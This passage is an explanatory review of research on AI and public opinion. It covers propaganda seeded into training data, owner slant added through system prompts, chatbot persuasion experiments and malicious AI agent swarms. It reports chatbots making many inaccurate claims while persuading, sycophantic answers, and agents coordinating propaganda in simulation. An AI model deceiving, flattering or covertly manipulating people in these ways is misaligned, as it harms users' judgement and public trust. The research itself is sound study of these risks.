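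Researchers can't retrain ChatGPT in this way, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in its answers. They asked GPT-3.5 identical questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Human judges who did not know which language each question had been asked in found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. The effect was stronger in newer and larger models. By an automated measure, the answer in Chinese was more favourable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in that language were more favourable to the country's government where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues have since repeated several of these tests on current models.

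None of this proves what any company trained its models on, and Waight and colleagues accept that each result alone has other possible explanations. But the causal explanation is much more convincing with their experiment on Llama 2 than it would be with only the correlation across countries.

The web text that AI assistants learn from may be getting worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) draws on 118 million state-media articles found in web text used for training. Among English-language pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise is an artefact, because the parent of Voice of America was reclassified as controlled in 2025. With labels from 2022, the share still rises from 33% to 82%. Much of the recent jump came from independent broadcasters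 blocking the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, which controlled outlets mostly did not do. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but they make up 17.8% of pages in Uyghur. Assistants that look things up are also exposed. When Li and colleagues had models consult one country's state media about a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

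Governments may have produced these effects unintentionally, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, appears to be trying to produce them. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM (2026)*, apparently more to get them into AI models than to attract human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

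A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated Kremlin falsehoods far less often. Researchers in Manchester and Bern asked four chatbots 13 questions based on such falsehoods, several times each, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. Another 7% or so cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim, usually with some warning. Almost all the citations came in answers to questions about obscure subjects that hardly anyone except Pravda had covered. The researchers call such a gap a "data void" and conclude that missing information is a bigger problem than manipulation. But the two explanations overlap, since a propagandist can invent an obscure story and then be the only source on it.

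The network's pages are reaching the sources developers use for text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Their presence there doesn't mean that any model has learned from them. DFRLab got one of Meta's models to reproduce an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but couldn't do the same with material from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive.

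Developers can leave known propaganda sites out of training data, as the makers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network, but this doesn't remove propaganda narratives that appear on other sites. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained readers labelled 2,183 search results. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the results that supported a Russian propaganda narrative, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. Likewise, only 12% of the matching Chinese documents in Waight and colleagues' study came from a known government or news site.

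### Slant added by an owner

The company that runs an AI assistant can change what people are told much faster than any propagandist could. An assistant's answers depend on its training and on written instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't normally see. Editing one sentence of the prompt can alter millions of conversations the same day.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, is the best-documented case. In May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. As Waight and colleagues note, xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a political topic. The company called the change unauthorised and started publishing Grok's instructions. In July 2025, after receiving new instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler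 in public posts. xAI apologised and removed that wording from the instructions.

A quieter change in the same month is probably a better guide to what deliberate slant would look like. Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and Grok's answer soon changed to low birth rates. The *New York Times* reported the episode and found that updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions it tried. Many people noticed because Musk announced his intentions and Grok posts in public. A company that slightly adjusted private answers without saying so would be much harder to catch.

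An AI assistant's slant can also influence people who never ask it for an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a tool that the researchers had set to suggest sentence continuations favouring one side. They were about twice as likely as those without the tool to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved in the same direction. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found similar shifts on subjects such as the death penalty. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

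These experiments measured opinions shortly after a single task, so the shifts may fade. But people use writing tools every day, and someone writing an email isn't on guard against persuasion.

### Private realities or a common view

Researchers disagree about whether AI assistants will split the public into private realities. Those who expect this point out that assistants already flatter users, that companies profit when users come back, and that a system that remembers its user can tailor every answer. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which AI systems filter nearly everything that reaches some people, leaving them in closed bubbles. PsyPost reports that Rathje and colleagues warn of AI "echo chambers".

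Others expect assistants to bring people's beliefs closer together. Developers train the leading models on much the same text and tune them to favour well-supported answers. Unlike social media, an assistant will give almost the same reply to a believer in a flat earth and an astronomer who ask about the shape of the earth.

The best-known evidence for the second view is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. Belief hardly changed among control participants, who chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Two months later the effect had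 not shrunk. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated none of them false.

This result is impressive because many psychologists considered this kind of belief almost immune to argument. It does not show that everyday use of an assistant has the same effect, because the researchers had instructed the model to change participants' minds. Someone who believes the moon landing was staged would not normally give an assistant that instruction, and may well ask it for more evidence to support the belief.

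Conlon and Schwardmann tested AI in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policy to support. After participants said which way they were leaning, some talked to an AI before deciding and others decided without one. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who began on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the AI than if they didn't. A second version, instructed to be far more sycophantic, removed most of this effect but still did not drive people apart.

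Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the AI would push people further apart. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophancy, but the alternative was a chatbot that told users they were wrong. People may prefer chatbots to be about as flattering as they already are.

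The number game and the 30 decisions seem to give opposite results, and the most likely reason is that the AI supplied different kinds of information. In Batista and Griffiths' game it supplied only examples, so once those fitted the user's guess, the user could learn nothing more from them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks it had information that the user had not considered, and even its flattering answers included some of it. If that is right, assistants should bring people together on subjects where good evidence is plentiful and divide them most where the assistants have the least information, for example about a private quarrel of which they hear one side, or a rumour that no reliable source has covered.

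The evidence so far favours convergence on most questions. But all of these experiments were short, and the fear of private realities concerns people who confide in one assistant for years. No experiment has yet followed such users long enough to settle the matter.

### When everyone asks the same source

Convergence would protect a society only if people converged on the truth. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that shows what people can lose by relying on a common source. If 1,001 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right, because their mistakes cancel out. If they all instead adopt the answer of one assistant that is right 90% of the time, each person is much better informed, but one time in ten everybody is wrong together and nobody is left to point out the mistake.

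People shared newspapers and prejudices long before AI, so their judgements were never independent, but assistants may narrow the range of sources further. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compared the news sites that seven AI systems cite with the sites that people visit. It used a standard index of market concentration, which rises as fewer companies hold larger shares. Grouped by owner, the AI citations were between 1.11 and 1.79 times as concentrated as the visits. At those rates, a market with six equal owners would become as concentrated as one with between three and five. The systems also tended to cite a country's state-controlled outlets when the question was in that country's language, which fits what Waight and colleagues found in the training data.

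Carragher leaves it to later work to measure whether readers follow the citations. If people stop visiting news sites, those sources may shrink. An essay in Prospect points out that assistants rely on expensive reporting while taking away the advertising income that pays for it. With fewer reporters, propagandists would be the only source on more subjects.

A source that many people share is also an attractive target for anyone who wants to influence what they believe. To slant the news in a country with a dozen independent newspapers, somebody has to buy or frighten most of the owners. If most people rely on two or three assistants, a few edits to the assistants' instructions might be enough. Forethought similarly calls AI systems a "big lever" over what people believe. Page's hopes also depend on competition and transparency keeping the companies' influence over content small.

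### The case that AI could improve collective reasoning

Forethought nevertheless thinks that AI could make societies much better at working out what is true. Checking a claim takes time and expertise, and AI greatly reduces how much of each people need. Forethought imagines tools that trace any claim back to its origin, flag misleading posts across the whole internet, highlight manipulative wording, or show how often a politician's past statements turned out to be true. If anyone could check a claim in seconds, people would gain less by lying. Other tools could give ordinary people forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters.

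Forethought argues for acting early because of feedback effects. People with good tools for reasoning are better at choosing good tools, whereas people with bad ones may not realise that they need anything better. AI-written text also ends up in the training data of later models, so accurate answers now make accurate answers more likely later, and the same is true of errors. Societies have usually corrected themselves in the past, partly because spreading falsehoods took a lot of human effort and provoked opposition. Forethought worries that AI makes that effort unnecessary and changes things faster than people can adapt. It also acknowledges that there are limits to how bad things can get, because people are not infinitely suggestible and events keep contradicting false beliefs.

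A third of those who use chatbots for news already ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute. This use is especially common in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free. Whether it helps depends on the assistant's own sources, and Waight and colleagues' results suggest that those are worst in such places. Among the keenest followers of news, 18% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who look at the news once a day, so the people who would gain most from an easy way to check a claim are the least likely to use chatbots this way.

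## How far AI can change minds in conversation

A writing tool or assistant can shift people's opinions without anyone intending it. A chatbot told to win an argument should shift them further. Researchers have measured how far in a series of large experiments, most of which use the same design.

Participants, usually paid members of an online survey panel, first rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns each of them at random to one of two groups. One group talks with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for the statement. The control group talks with a chatbot about something neutral, or has no conversation at all. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the gap between the groups' average final ratings:

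$$\text{effect} = \bar{A}_{\text{persuasive chat}} - \bar{A}_{\text{control}}$$

If the averages are 58 and 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. Participants were assigned to conversations at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and the persuasive chat very probably caused the gap.

A 10-point effect is an average, so everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people by 50 points while the rest didn't move. The share who changed sides may not be one in ten, because it depends on how many people started near the middle. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, while someone who goes from 45 to 55 now supports it. The effect is an even weaker guide to votes, since people rarely choose a party based on a single policy.

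### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In the largest experiments of this kind, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). There were 76,977 participants according to the preprint, but 42,357 according to a summary of the published version. The difference may be because some people took part more than once.

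The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52%.

The researchers then looked for what made some chatbots more persuasive than others:

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
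| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5 |
| Sending the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training had a larger gap in persuasiveness than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

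Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with the GPT-4o of August 2024, but helped the big commercial models much less. People can apparently build a persuasive chatbot without using the best models, and so without the safeguards that come with them.

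Telling the model to use facts made it more persuasive than seven other instructions did, including instructions to tell stories. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

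Many of these claims were false, however. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the more persuasive GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

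Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce a lot of evidence soon runs out of good evidence and keeps making claims without it.

On the same day, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which studied persuasion about candidates instead of policies. More than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.5 points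 towards him, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, which puts the larger shift at roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the two previous elections. David Rand, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect" but still well above what campaign advertisements achieve.

Opinions moved further among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, and furthest among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump long before, while few had thought much about psychedelics. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so knowing this was not enough to protect them.

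### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A chatbot that moves people's views by 10 points may still be no better than a good human advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments, in which humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. A website paired each person with a human or an AI model for a typed conversation, without telling them which. The models included GPT-4o and much newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

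Some of the human persuaders were ordinary panel members, and others were the best performers from a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The top performer would win £1,000, and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI.

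| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The most persuasive human, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

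The AI's own effect was only slightly larger than GPT-4o's 11.8 points in the 2025 experiments. The issues were different, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that persuasiveness has grown more slowly than many other AI abilities.

Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which may have been chance.

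The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to reply about as slowly and briefly as they did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds and keep to about 55 words. The estimated difference between these models and the debaters was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

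The researchers randomly chose which participants met the slower AI, so this test shows that the AI's lead depended on writing more text, faster. Per word, it argued no better than a well-prepared debater. Because length and speed changed together, the test does not show which mattered more. The number of claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12.

The number of claims most likely explains the differences in persuasive effect. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in that effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and AI. Participants rated the slower AI lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and less on how well they felt understood. But this part of the evidence is only a correlation, because nobody has yet varied the number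 of claims at random while keeping message length fixed.

The chat rules probably also held the humans back, by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Campaign staff with a file of ready-made answers might do better.

In the final experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to the same charity. Each participant had a real but tiny sum at stake, a £1 bonus they could keep or give away. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

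### Why an earlier review found parity

In December 2025, the pooled evidence still suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

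The two results are compatible. Hölbling and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2025, and those studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Typing slowly is no disadvantage when a person has all afternoon to write one short message, so the speed test would lead us to expect a draw. The individual results also varied widely, so AI could win some contests easily even though the average is near zero.

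Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The first experiment also tested campaign advertisements. They measured the share of people who supported a policy afterwards, so their figures can't be compared with scores on the 0 to 100 scale. Chatbots that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents raised support by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical chat had seven turns and about 600 words from the chatbot, so the advertisement may well have been more persuasive per minute.

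Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Surprisingly, the instruction to use facts, copied from the 2025 experiments, did not make the models more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok a little but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations were more persuasive when they urged people to do something, such as call a state representative, but not when they relied on named sources and numbers.

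This is stronger evidence against one particular instruction than against the importance of facts. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were rather than counting claims, and a model may already make plenty of claims without the instruction. Lin and colleagues forbade their chatbots to use facts, which made them less persuasive, but Chen and colleagues object that such a ban might make a model worse at everything. The link between claims and persuasion is therefore strong for the models and instructions that Hackenburg's teams used, and less certain for others.

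### Tailoring arguments to the person

Before these experiments, much of the worry about AI persuasion concerned personalisation, where a machine chooses its arguments to suit your age, politics and fears. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the model each person's starting opinion and reasons, training it on the profiles of earlier participants, and using those profiles to choose between draft replies. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added as much as one point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that messages tailored to a person's characteristics were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

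One likely reason is that any conversation is already tailored, because the chatbot answers the objection the person has just typed. That objection is a far better guide to what might change their mind than their age or party. Guessing from someone's traits can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals and found that messages aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, while correctly aimed messages beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

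Some studies do find a benefit from personalisation. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated political messages as more persuasive when these matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politician. However, the study compared liberal messages with conservative ones. If a mismatched message puts people off, a matched one will be rated higher even if it is no better than a neutral one. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent.

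A few demographic facts are a poor stand-in for what a commercial assistant can now remember about its user. After months of conversation, it could have a record of which arguments had worked on someone before and what was worrying them that week. In the nearest test, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. How close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered or had information about them. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed.

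The study covered only five days and examined advice, not persuasion, so the effect of long-term memory on persuasion is still unknown. But if familiarity alone builds trust, an assistant could become influential without a detailed profile of its users.

### From opinions to actions

Most of these results are ratings on a scale, and people who change a rating may not act on their new view. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

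The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Of eight instructions given to the chatbots, the one to use facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign the petition. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, and won signatures mostly among people who already agreed with it.

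Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, and warn that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, and with so little variation a real correlation would be hard to detect. Even so, an experiment that measures only opinions will miss the effect on people who already agree and only need prompting to act.

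### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after a similar time. In September 2026 the team that had tested the debaters contacted its participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect of the conversations about conspiracy theories had not shrunk after two months, and nobody has fully explained this exception.

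A lasting shift of 1.9 points is small, but it helps to rule out one doubt about the method, that participants might raise their ratings only to please the researchers. It is hard to see why they would still be doing so ten months later. Nobody has tested whether a second or third conversation would add to the effect of the first, which matters a great deal if people talk to an assistant every day.

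### Limits of the experiments

The study's design probably makes persuasion look easier than it is. The researchers paid people to spend around 14 minutes on a political argument, and few would do so unpaid. Nobody argued the other side, as a rival campaign would. All the participants had also volunteered to talk about politics with a stranger online.

The comparison with human experts also has limits. All the conversations were typed, which suits a language model better than a canvasser. Face to face, people can use their voice, standing and sympathy, and nobody can produce 294 words in under a second. The persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. The results do not show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or family doctor, who starts with trust that the debaters lacked.

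### Many facts, some of them false

If manipulation means deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, a chatbot that offers true and relevant facts is not manipulating anyone. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* takes roughly this view of the studies in *Science* and *Nature*, attributing the chatbots' influence more to the accumulation of factual claims than to psychological manipulation.

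That is too generous where many of the claims are false. Someone who runs a chatbot knowing that almost a third of its claims are inaccurate is deceiving people, even if nobody planned any particular lie. Audiences have little protection against this. In the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. False claims were also about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones.

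True claims can be a problem too if they come fast enough. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may persuade people a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without assessing the claims on it. The first two are close to rational persuasion, while the third bypasses judgement, and the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

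Few experiments have isolated techniques that people would normally call manipulative. The study of harmful manipulation by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues measured the combined effect of honest and manipulative cues. The petition experiments came closer, since their eight strategies included stirring up emotion, making people anticipate regret, and winning a small commitment before asking for a larger one. Escalating commitments raised signing by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for facts about the issue and 23.7 for a chatbot free to combine all the strategies. This kind of pressure therefore worked somewhat better than information, but none of these techniques has to involve deceit, and the experiment did not separate honest uses from dishonest ones.

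In a study by Wei and colleagues, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four arguments with a chatbot. In one of the first two, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers then told participants about the sensing, and the chatbot received the data again in one of the last two. While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all four arguments, they moved towards its position 53% of the time when it had the data and 26% when it did not.

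The sample is very small. When the chatbot had the heartbeat data, it also had instructions to work out the person's state of mind and adjust its tone, and it asked fewer questions and made more statements. The instructions may therefore have contributed as much to the result as the data.

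## From persuasive conversations to manipulation of whole populations

To manipulate a whole population through conversation, someone must reach people, hold their attention, change their views, make the new views outlast forgetting and rival messages, and get people to act on them. The experiments that found effects of around ten points paid participants to join the conversations and stay engaged, and mostly measured how much their views changed.

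Losses at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 10 million voters and that 5% of them have a proper conversation with a campaign's chatbot. Suppose also that a net 3% of those people switch to the campaign's candidate, after subtracting anyone whom the conversation put off. The campaign gains 15,000 votes:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.03 = 15{,}000$$

In a two-candidate race, each voter who switches sides changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the gap changes by 30,000 votes, or 0.3% of the total if everyone votes. If a third of the effect lasts a month, as in the experiments before the 2024 American election, the gap changes by only 10,000 votes. Replies from the other campaign would reduce the change further.

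That is too little to decide most national elections, but some are extremely close. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. In 2020 Joe Biden's leads in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin added up to about 43,000 votes, so the Electoral College would have tied if roughly 21,500 Biden voters, spread across those states in the right proportions, had switched to Donald Trump. A small effect can therefore decide a close election if the campaign correctly predicts which places will be decisive.

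The assumption that 5% of voters are reached is probably the most generous in the example. Several American campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 midterms. One Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent over 3 million messages and got about 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. At that rate, texting all 10 million voters once would start about 117,000 conversations and win 3,500 votes before any decay. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that another campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted, and that only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

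### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns care less about how persuasive a conversation is than about the cost of each vote it wins. The best-known estimate is in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a preprint by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, the team that later compared seven chatbots with campaign advertisements. They estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with ordinary campaign methods. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies how AI affects society, gives the top of the chatbot range as $75, from the published version.

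The calculation starts from an experiment in which a chatbot and a three-minute video each argued for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The researchers then found out what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot by advertising on Meta's platforms, with and without a $1 reward, and checking prices on the survey platform Prolific.

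| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisement with $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The third column largely determines the result. People watch an advertisement less carefully at home than in a paid survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the measured effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The team used 1% for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any chatbot method in the table. Even at 1%, it would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded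 voter at the prices Google quotes, which are far below the $50 per thousand views that campaign staff reported paying in 2024.

There is some reason to treat the two differently, since someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot is presumably paying attention, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But the transcripts showed that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta, so 100% is too high for the Meta group. Chen and colleagues are open about both assumptions. Their estimate helps test whether chatbots could plausibly be cheaper, but it doesn't establish that they are.

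A "persuaded voter" in these figures is someone who agrees with a policy five weeks later. Winning that person's vote for a candidate would cost more by either method.

Only about 5 cents of the $3.68 was spent on running the AI. The rest went on advertisements to find someone willing to talk, so even free AI would hardly change the total. A more persuasive chatbot would lower it much more, since doubling the lasting effect halves the cost. Newer models have done better against advertisements than the two that Chen and colleagues tested.

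Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are hard to use at scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the reward, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. They estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 voters, while a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. Both methods therefore persuade roughly one in 2,000 of the people who see the advertisement. Prolific is the cheapest source of conversations but has only about 110,000 active American users, enough to persuade 5,500 voters.

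### Faking a crowd

Most people who read an argument online never join it. They skim the replies and get an impression of what others think. Someone who secretly controls many of those replies can change that impression without having a long conversation with anyone.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could manipulate whole populations. *Science* published the paper in January 2026, and its 22 authors include several who ran the persuasion experiments. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same text on a schedule, so platforms could find them by looking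 for accounts that behaved too much alike.

People reasonably give weight to what others believe, especially when those others seem to have formed their views independently. A swarm exploits this by making one operator look like many strangers. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether a new water charge is fair, and assumes each supportive comment is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the charge is fair as if it is not. Ten independent comments would raise the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is 98% confidence. If one operator wrote all ten, the comments are not independent and together deserve at most the weight of one, which would justify only 60% confidence.

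Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a swarm could plant the same opinion in communities that normally disagree, so that the opinion seems to have support from all sides. A swarm could also give each community a different version of events, making it harder for them to agree. The researchers also worry about harassment, in which thousands of apparently spontaneous attacks could drive a journalist or politician out of public life before anyone discovered that the attackers were software.

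These claims are conditional, and the evidence so far is mostly indirect. The closest thing to a test of coordination is a simulation from the University of Southern California, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025). The researchers put AI agents with a propaganda goal on an artificial social network alongside agents playing ordinary users. Propagandist agents that were told which other accounts shared their goal coordinated almost as closely as those that could deliberate and vote on a plan. They amplified each other's posts and converged on the same messages. The ordinary users were also AI, so the simulation shows that such agents can organise themselves but does not test whether they would change people's minds.

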